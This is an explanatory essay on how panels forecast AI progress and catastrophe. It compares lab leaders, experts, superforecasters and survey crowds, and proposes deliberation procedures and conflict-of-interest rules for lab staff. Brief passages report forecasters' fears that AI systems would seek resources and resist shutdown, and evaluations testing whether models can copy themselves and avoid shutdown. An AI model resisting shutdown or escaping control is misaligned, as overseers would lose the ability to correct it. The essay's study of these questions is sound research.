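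As a correction, Todd writes that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised within six months would take six to 18. This rule is useful for short forecasts but vague for longer ones, because it could mean either that leaders are typically up to a year late or that they typically take up to three times as long as they say. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Late 2026 was then about 21 months away, so the first reading gives a date no later than the end of 2027, while the second allows for one as late as the middle of 2030.

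Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued against the forecast, whose deadline is a few months away. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, one of the disciplines on Anthropic's list, but the forecast will come true only if AI also reaches the predicted level in most of the others.

Many leaders' statements can't be scored. Amodei has said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which no outcome could disprove. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that he also told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". That claim can be scored because it is clear and has a deadline. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw such predictions as marketing that helps to justify enormous investments.

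The argument for inviting leaders, that they err in the opposite direction from everyone else, therefore rests on public statements, which leaders choose to make and journalists choose to repeat. An organiser who invites a chief executive should ask for the probability that an event will happen by a given date, as she would ask any other panellist, and expect the answer to differ from the executive's public statements.

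### A worried and optimistic crowd

People without a company to promote can also expect fast progress. AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter to forecast what would happen during 2025. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI analysed their answers.

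| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
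| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, though they did less well on Cybench. They also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Just over a third of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and averaged over the seven questions, 77% of those ranges contained it. For revenue, only 58% did.

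A shorter horizon explains part of their success, because LEAP's worst misses were on forecasts for 2030. But it can't explain the gap on FrontierMath. Early in 2025, these forecasters expected a score of about 40% by the end of that year. Most LEAP members answered months later, with more recent information, and still expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

The revenue forecast went wrong for two reasons. The survey quoted a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of the year the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters then assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

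Their record on risk was weaker. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the survey asked whether particular ratings would rise in 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26 on these questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

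Forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help with such weapons to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI thinks this doubt was the main reason their weapons forecasts were wrong, and notes that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in another study. Some forecasters also assumed that companies would avoid reporting alarming results. Lab staff are well placed to judge how managers handle bad news. But OpenAI sets its own ratings, so an OpenAI employee who answered these questions would be predicting a decision by her colleagues, and might influence it.

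People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference was well within chance. In the 2022 tournament, risk estimates were also unrelated to short-term accuracy. In both cases, an organiser would have learned little about members' short-term accuracy from their long-term views.

### No scores for lab staff

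None of these exercises shows whether lab employees forecast better than similar people outside the labs. The tournament compared domain experts with superforecasters. Todd scored company leaders, who are few and speak for their firms. Epoch AI grouped its forecasters by when they expected human-level machines and didn't compare them by employer.

LEAP could make the comparison, but only 20 of the 339 experts in its first surveys worked at the five leading companies. With groups of 20 and 319, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least 2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/319), or about 0.65 standard deviations. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants in the 2022 tournament was 0.18. Detecting a gap that small would require about 480 people in each group. Asking the same people many questions would make each person's score less noisy, but it wouldn't make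 20 employees representative of lab staff.

A fair test would also need to match the groups. If lab staff beat professors at predicting benchmark scores, they might know unpublished results, or they might just follow benchmarks more closely. The organiser could pair each employee with an outsider who has a similar technical background and similar expectations about AI, ask both the same questions on the same day, and record which unreleased results the employee had seen. Any remaining advantage on questions related to those results would be a reasonable estimate of how much private information improves forecasts.

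The AI Digest survey came close to such a test by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast afterwards was about 10% above it. OpenAI staff who already knew o3's score could have made the better forecast before the announcement. The comparison is rough, since different people answered before and after, and it covers only one benchmark. It suggests that seeing one important result early can remove most of the error from a year-ahead forecast on the same benchmark, and that people then tend to overreact to the result.

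### Mixing groups that err the same way

On FrontierMath, the median expert forecast 75% for 2030 and the median member of the public forecast 50%. The true figure will be at least 94%, so averaging the two forecasts to get 62.5% would have been more accurate than relying on the public alone, but still far too low. Mixing experts and superforecasters in 2022 would have had the same limitation, because both groups' forecasts were too low on AI and too high on climate technology.

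Mixing insiders and outsiders helps more when the truth lies between their forecasts, as it may for company leaders and everyone else. Even then, weighting the groups equally can give a worse forecast than using the better group alone. If leaders expect a new capability in 12 months, outsiders expect it in 48, and it arrives after 18, the average forecast of 30 months is off by 12 months, while the leaders' forecast is off by only six. When two groups err on opposite sides of the truth, their equal average beats the better group only if the worse group's error is less than three times as large. Here it is five times as large. The mixed panel would still have done much better than the outsiders alone, and the organiser wouldn't have known beforehand which group was closer.

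Questions about AI capability at least make it possible to check whose forecasts are more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away that track the accuracy of each type of forecaster, and treats the results as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. This seems right for forecasts of the pace of AI, but the case is much weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, because the only direct evidence, from the 2022 tournament, shows no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

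Scoring can still correct one part of a risk estimate, the chance of rapid progress. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and its average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. If we leave out the moderate scenario and treat the other 77% as slow progress, the total risk is 0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 1% = 1.9%. If a run of bad scores on capability questions led the panel to raise its chance of rapid progress to 60%, the total would rise to 3.4%. Even if the panel became certain of rapid progress, the total would be only 5%.

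Anyone who thinks the risk is 25% must therefore disagree with the panel about both how likely rapid progress is and how dangerous it would be. Organisers can score forecasts of a few of the steps that lead to harm, such as whether a model gives real help to a novice trying to make a weapon. The panel's forecasts for that step were too low. Organisers can't yet score forecasts of the later steps, including whether anyone would use that help and whether governments would stop them.

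## Deciding whether the two sides should deliberate

Nobody has shown that lab staff forecast AI better or worse than outsiders, so an organiser can't pick the stronger side. She can let each side hear what the other knows before anyone gives a final forecast. This may help, but discussion can make every member more accurate and still make the panel's average forecast less accurate.

### What people gain and lose by talking

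Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance that a lab's next model will pass a test. Nine members say 40%. The tenth works at the lab, has seen the result and says 90%. Her knowledge raises the average by only five points, to 45%. If she is free to tell the others what she saw, they can all move close to 90%.

Discussion also shows when people have read a question differently. One member of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues noticed such a difference when reading other members' comments about AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. Nobody had settled whether to count all the harm such a system does or only the extra harm compared with doing the job without AI.

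The same conversation goes wrong if the tenth member is enthusiastic but hasn't seen any result. The others may assume from her employer or seniority that she knows something, and people tend to overrate secret information anyway. If she says only that she can't discuss it, they can't tell whether she has seen a result.

Deliberation can make a panel's average forecast less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose ten unbiased members have errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale used earlier, and a correlation ρ of 0.3. The expected squared error of their average is 0.036 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.133. If they learn from discussion, σ might fall to 0.5, but if they also adopt one another's views, ρ might rise to 0.7. The expected squared error of the average would then be 0.025 × (1 + 9 × 0.7) = 0.183. A member's typical error would fall from a factor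 of 4 to a factor of 3.2, but the panel's would rise from a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. The panel would also look more certain to the organiser, because the spread among its members' answers would fall from 0.50 to 0.27.

There is evidence that discussion can improve forecasts. In the American tournament that produced the first superforecasters, volunteers who shared information and reasons in teams forecast better than those who worked alone. But their questions were mostly about geopolitics and were resolved soon enough for teams to learn who had been right, which a panel on AI catastrophe can't do.

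A Delphi study is meant to let panel members see each other's reasons without knowing the rank of whoever gave them. The repeated rounds may also reduce wishful thinking, as they did in the studies that Ecken and colleagues analysed. But even with anonymity, a member who sees that most of the panel disagrees with her may move towards the majority without having learned anything.

### Four months of persuasion in 2022

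The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested discussion on a larger scale, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists. In the first of four stages, each person forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. The organisers merged these into mixed teams for the third stage, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments.

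Members could win prizes for explaining their forecasts well. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers also paid people for correctly predicting what the experts and the superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This rewards forecasters for understanding the other side without requiring them to agree with it. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, superforecasters did better at this than experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another.

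These were the median forecasts at the end. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

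Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Neither side had an obvious reason to defer to the other, since the two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions scored so far.

The experts' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so the relative gap is widest for the near future. Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

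Some people blame the choice of participants for the stalemate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. The experts were also an unrepresentative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed to argue the experts' side may have been an unusually committed minority.

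Others doubt the two sides argued hard enough. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when some had run out of energy, and nobody had to post in the forum at that stage. McCluskey's main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed them to Judea Pearl's work on causality, which made the problem look solvable. It is hard to address doubts that specifically across 59 questions.

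### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some members of the worried group.

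The organisers designed the study to address the earlier complaints. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online debates turned combative. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

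Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

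The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the public and political response to GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Much of the small movement therefore came from the news and might have happened without any discussion.

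Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Sceptics knew that the worried group feared AI systems would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. The worried group knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory without real examples.

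The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

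The sceptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimate of the risk. They collected about 250 ideas and tested 33. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

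A sceptic with consistent beliefs can give herself only a small chance of a large rise in her forecast. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to reach each one. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of reaching 1% by 2030, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. An organiser who expects a few weeks of discussion to bring such a person near 20% is expecting her to discover that she was badly wrong.

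Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, so lab staff might barely change anyone's estimate of the risk by telling the panel about their next model's abilities, which are among the things they know best. Results of tests for dangerous behaviour would be more useful, because the sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of it, and the worried group said that years without any would reassure them. The worried group's other strong cruxes were mostly about research on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, which lab staff also know well.

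The 2022 and 2023 studies both set specialists against generalists, so neither shows directly what would happen if lab staff deliberated with outsiders. A dispute about unpublished facts might be easier to settle than one about how the world works. Even so, other researchers who collaborate with their opponents don't often report a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scholars, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

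### The 272 experts and the nine from frontier companies

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025. Members rated 24 risks from AI, including false information, cyberattacks, unemployment and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Each member judged the severity only of risks within their expertise, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

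On average they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no further steps. Dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five still had a chance above 10%. The risks overlap, and the researchers didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, so the figures can't be added up to show that one is nearly certain.

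Only nine of the 227 panel members who stated what kind of organisation they worked for were at frontier AI companies (4%), compared with 102 at universities. At that rate, about five of the 120 specialists in dangerous capabilities and one or two of the 34 in environmental harm would have come from a frontier company. The panel assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. Lab staff might have disputed this out of self-interest, or because they know what a developer can realistically prevent, but either way there were too few of them to shift a median.

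Saeri and colleagues publish the final ratings but don't compare lab staff with other members or report how much the ratings changed between rounds. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the rounds brought members' views closer together, or whether insiders' and outsiders' views changed differently. Also, 58 members, 21% of the total, left before the end. If people who felt outnumbered were more likely to leave, the remaining ratings would look closer together even if nobody had changed their mind.

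Some of the study's methods are still worth copying, and others are worth avoiding. Between rounds, members saw charts of the group's answers and the other members' anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries above the comments. The comments show that people felt free to argue. One member complained that others were ignoring the part users play in producing toxic content, and another called an earlier argument about biased training data wishful thinking. The comments also showed that members had interpreted the question about the welfare of AI systems differently. Some considered harm to the systems and others harm to humans, so the researchers left that risk out of their main charts.

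To save time, the researchers also filled in each person's previous answers, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged. And every member could read the same AI summary, so if it misstated one side's argument, the whole panel might have accepted the error.

The researchers defined consensus for ratings of responsibility and vulnerability but didn't force agreement on the probabilities. For severity, they published averages and combined distributions, because asking members for a single level would have hidden their uncertainty. Members differed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, so the 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities covers sharply different views.

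### An order of rounds

A panel that mixes lab staff with outsiders can exchange facts and still keep most of its independence if the organiser runs the rounds in this order:

1. Collect private first estimates. Members answer alone, without background figures, and write down their reasons and what they took the question to mean. Choose percentages or odds and stick to one. When the 2022 tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the estimates came out about a million times lower.
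2. Send everyone the same written briefing. It should include definitions, current figures with their sources, and any facts that lab staff are free to release. Mark each fact as public, checked by the organiser in confidence, or unchecked.
3. Show the reasons without names or employers. Give the cases for high and low estimates equal space, even if most of the panel is on one side, and remove details that would identify a lab.
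4. Ask for a second estimate on a blank form. Members who change their answer say whether the cause was a new fact, a misread question, an argument or simply other people's views.
5. Stop there. Keep both sets of estimates, and report the spread and the remaining disagreements without asking anyone to defend an outlying answer in front of the group.

Panelists give their first estimates before the briefing so that an error in it can't affect every answer. LEAP's members, for example, all started from a figure for AI use at work that the economists who produced it later roughly doubled. If the panel's average jumps after the briefing, the organiser can look for the figure that caused it.

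It is harder to decide whether to show the group's numbers along with the reasons. A member who has misread the question can see from the numbers that she is far from everyone else, but she also learns where the majority is. The organiser already asks members in step 1 how they read the question, so she can correct misreadings privately and hold back the numbers until the second estimates are in. She should check low answers as carefully as high ones.

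Hiding employers also makes it harder to judge what members say. A claim that a lab's managers ignored a warning deserves more weight from someone who was in the room than from someone repeating a rumour. The briefing partly solves this, because the organiser can check who is in a position to know and say so alongside the fact. It doesn't help when a lab employee can't share what she knows even with the organiser. Her forecast can still count in the first round, but other members shouldn't move towards it on trust.

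On a small panel, members may guess who wrote what even when comments are anonymous. If the only two lab employees both come from OpenAI, a detailed comment about training will reveal that one of them wrote it. The organiser can paraphrase such comments and let the writer check the wording. This takes time, but it also keeps the writer's style from identifying her.

Some participants in the 2022 tournament thought comment threads were a poor way to change anyone's mind and wanted calls. The 2023 study included many calls, but participants' views still changed little, so calls aren't worth giving up anonymity for across a whole panel. They may be worth it for two members who disagree about a specific fact, if a moderator first has each summarise the other's case. Both should then give their second estimates privately.

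Five questions would be a sensible limit for a panel that includes lab staff, who may have little time. The rounds should be about two weeks apart, because news can change forecasts as much as arguments do. To separate the two effects, a large panel could randomly assign half its members to give their second forecasts before seeing the briefing or the reasons. Any extra change in the other half's forecasts would then be due to what they read or to chance.

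A second round isn't always worthwhile. If lab staff can't release any facts, the questions are clear, and the members already know one another's arguments, the organiser would do better to use the first estimates and spend the money on recruiting people who haven't been part of the same discussions.

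## Choosing seats, roles and conflict rules

Lab staff can tell a panel what they know without having a say in its conclusions. A few biased members barely move an average of many forecasts, but they can reverse a yes-or-no vote, so the organiser has to choose lab staff's role to suit the panel's task.

### Four roles for lab staff

As a **voting member**, a lab employee answers the same questions as everyone else, and her answers count towards the result. Her forecasts can draw on knowledge she can't explain, and the organiser can score them. But her biases also affect the result.

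A **witness** briefs the panel and answers questions but doesn't vote. Members can press her for detail and decide how far to trust her. However, her employer will usually choose who speaks and what they may reveal, and nobody scores her accuracy. A persuasive witness can have more influence than a voting member because she can change every member's vote.

A **reviewer** reads the draft report and points out mistakes. This takes a few hours, and a company has a reason to correct errors about itself, such as an overestimate of the computing power it used to train a model. But by then the panel has mostly reached its conclusions, and a reviewer may also press for gentler wording. Publishing the comments next to the panel's replies would discourage such pressure.

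If lab staff have **no role**, the panel relies on published information, independent evaluators and any legal power it has to demand documents. Nobody can say that the labs shaped the forecast, but the panel may miss facts that would have changed it.

### What existing panels do

| Body | Can company staff sit? | Who decides | What members disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | No | 60 independent experts, by simple majority when they issue an alert | Jobs, funding, shares and family interests, in a public declaration |
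| UN scientific panel | Yes, at most two from one organisation | 40 members, by broad consensus | Financial, professional and personal conflicts, to the UN |
| International AI Safety Report | As reviewers | The chair has the final say on who writes it | The report lists its writers and the organisations that reviewed it |
| US drug advisory committees | One industry representative, who can't vote | Outside scientists vote, then the FDA decides | Financial interests; the FDA publishes any waivers |
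| Microsoft–OpenAI panel | Not announced | The panel would verify OpenAI's claim | Not announced |

The EU's panel has the strictest rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members advise the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

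The European Commission publishes a declaration of interests for every member of its scientific panel. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) requires candidates to list five years of jobs, consulting, advisory posts and research funding, any holding above €10,000 in a company with an interest in the field, and relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. Candidates must also say whether they have held a position in which they defended an opinion in the field, so the form covers some of the reputational stakes that outsiders have. Declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. The Commission can appoint them but exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes.

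The ban applies only to current ties. The European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. It also includes Michael Chen of METR and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, two organisations that test the labs' models. A panel with no current insiders can therefore still have members who recently worked at a lab, or whose employers see unpublished results.

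The EU panel can also get private information without giving lab employees a seat. The member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company if at least a third of the panel agrees. The office decides within two weeks, and only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the documents. If an alert relied on them, nearly all the members voting on it would have to trust their colleagues' account. Members can also hold hearings with companies and others, and the Commission publishes who took part and what the panel concluded.

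The UN gives company staff full seats on its AI panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel and asked it for an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities and risks. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must keep their disclosures up to date. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 40 people, including one each from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, though not all of these companies train frontier models.

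Readers of the panel's work learn much less about its members' interests than the UN does. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel's first report contained no individual declarations and named the donors without saying how much they gave. They want a standing committee on conflicts and rules about when members must step aside. They say the European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the UN's climate science body, the IPCC, keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the AI panel, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of the idea.

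The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the disclosure requirement and members serving in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial, and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. But as Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out, the resolution left the panel's rules of procedure undefined. The IPCC, by contrast, has rules that cover conflicts of interest. Concerns about conflicts also extend beyond companies. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

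The disclaimer in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the text as a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so readers can't tell whether the company members disagreed with the academics about anything. A mixed panel that publishes only its consensus omits where insiders and outsiders differ, which is one of the more useful things it could report.

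The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives the chair the final decision on who joins the writing group. A secretariat works with governments to set up an advisory panel of experts and collects its comments on the draft. Companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the January 2025 edition. Reviewing is a suitable role for companies when a report summarizes published research, because its writers couldn't cite a lab's secrets anyway.

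Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. If all three agree about a risk, a reader shouldn't count them as three independent opinions.

On US drug committees, the law bars voting members from matters that affect their own finances unless the FDA grants a waiver. The agency can grant one if it judges that its need for the person's expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes the waiver before the meeting. The industry representative joins the discussion but doesn't vote, and she speaks for drug makers in general, not for her employer. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would keep company employees off its committees except where the law requires an industry seat. Those employees can still speak at the hearings as members of the public.

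Microsoft and OpenAI had the least transparent arrangement of the five. Under an agreement they announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to last until the panel verified such a claim, so both companies had a large stake in its decision. Their announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or who would choose them. In April 2026 the companies reportedly changed the deal so that the payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, which would leave the panel with little to decide. Anyone writing a similar contract should agree on the panel's members and their disclosures before there is a claim to judge, because afterwards each side will know which candidates are likely to favour it.

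### The case for keeping lab staff out

The panel must be credible to people who distrust the labs. Tucker and colleagues argue that a panel without independence is hard to distinguish from the many interest groups already trying to influence AI policy. One lab employee with a vote can undermine that trust even if she is scrupulously fair, because readers can't check her motives.

A panel may not need a lab insider's vote to get her knowledge. She can testify, evaluators can test the models, and a regulator can demand documents. Her vote would add only her judgement, and nobody has shown that lab staff judge better than outsiders with similar training. Ties to a company seem to shift votes on drug committees. She may also have to stay silent when her knowledge matters most, because a company guards its most alarming results closely.

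Excluding a lab insider does little harm to long-range forecasts, because a few months of foresight hardly improve a forecast for 2050. The small gain from including her is not worth losing the panel's reputation for independence.

### The case for giving them votes

Most other ways to get the facts depend on the company. Its lawyers prepare the witnesses and its managers redact the documents, as Anthropic's managers did with most of the evidence METR found most informative. An employee who gives an anonymous forecast doesn't need anyone to approve her wording. Her forecast can also reflect things an outsider wouldn't know to ask for, such as how worried her colleagues are about the next model.

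Excluding lab staff also doesn't make a panel neutral. The remaining outsiders have their own funders, reputations and shared habits of thought, and they have mostly underestimated the pace of AI. An organiser who bars lab staff to make the forecasts more accurate is assuming that outsiders are more reliable, and if she isn't sure of that, mixing the two groups protects her from relying on the wrong one.

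Voting members are also easier to hold accountable for mistakes than witnesses, because their votes leave a record that the organiser can score. A witness who misleads the panel may have far more influence than a voting member and leave no record except the votes of the people she convinced.

Which case is stronger depends mostly on whether anyone will be able to check the panel's answers and on how the panel turns them into a result.

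### Matching the role to the task

Lab staff should vote when the panel forecasts AI capabilities. The organiser can find out who was right within months or a few years, and private information helps more with these forecasts than with any others. But a member should not vote on an outcome she can influence, such as her own team's release date. The organiser should collect that forecast and report it separately.

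For forecasts of catastrophe, lab staff should vote on part of the question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares two leading ways of estimating such risks. One builds scenarios that run from a hazard to the harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones that lead to it. Both let an organiser divide a catastrophe into steps and ask different people about each step.

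Lab staff could then estimate whether a model will be able to help an attacker and whether its safeguards will hold. Virologists, security specialists and officials could estimate whether the attack would succeed and whether governments would contain it. Outsiders with relevant knowledge should also answer the questions assigned to lab staff. If lab staff put the chance that the safeguards fail at 10%, outsiders put it at 30%, and everything else is the same, the final risk figures will differ by a factor of three. Everyone can see that the whole gap comes from one step, which an evaluator may be able to test. Jackson and colleagues caution that it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers from experts for these networks, so the networks should have few steps.

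A panel that judges whether a lab has crossed a safety threshold should give that lab's staff no vote. Suppose 15 members vote independently, a majority decides, and the evidence is so balanced that each fair-minded member is equally likely to vote either way. The panel then has a 50% chance of finding that the lab crossed the threshold. If three members work for the lab and always vote no, eight of the other 12 must vote yes, and the chance falls to 19%. If the panel instead averaged forecasts, and the same three people each lowered theirs by 20 percentage points, the average would fall by only four points.

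Staff from rival labs shouldn't vote on this either. A finding against one company might help its competitors or bring stricter rules for every lab, so the organiser can't guess which result would benefit the rivals.

Lab staff are still essential as witnesses and, later, as fact-checkers. In their January 2026 auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured chances to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. They also recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. A threshold panel needs the same rule, because otherwise a lab loses nothing by sending a witness who declines to answer.

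### Rules for people who own shares

The same proposal contains the most detailed conflict rules written for this field. Under these rules, individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the company they assess, their pay shouldn't depend on what they find, and they should list their financial and advisory ties in public registers. People who move between labs and auditing organisations, in either direction, should wait through a cooling-off period. An auditing firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10 or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors could stay below that with so few frontier labs to audit.

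Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in these companies. Barring all of them might leave too few qualified auditors, but letting them take part without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. As a compromise, they propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they are auditing and disclose any indirect interest, while everyone else discloses what they own. Someone who has just left a lab could work under a lead auditor on a narrow technical task. They concede that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

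Some cases remain unresolved, such as the many people who own a little of these companies through index funds, and former employees of a private company who may be unable to sell their shares quickly even if they want to. Conflict rules are also harder to write for a forecasting panel than for an auditor. An auditor examines one company, so a rule about that company's shares is enough, but a forecast of AI catastrophe could affect the value of every lab.

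A panel could adapt the compromise by barring the chair and the people who draft the report from owning shares in any frontier lab. Voting members could keep their shares if they declared them and stepped aside from judgements about any company they part-own. Evaluators and academics should also declare how much of their organisation's income comes from labs, because that funding can matter more to them than a small shareholding.

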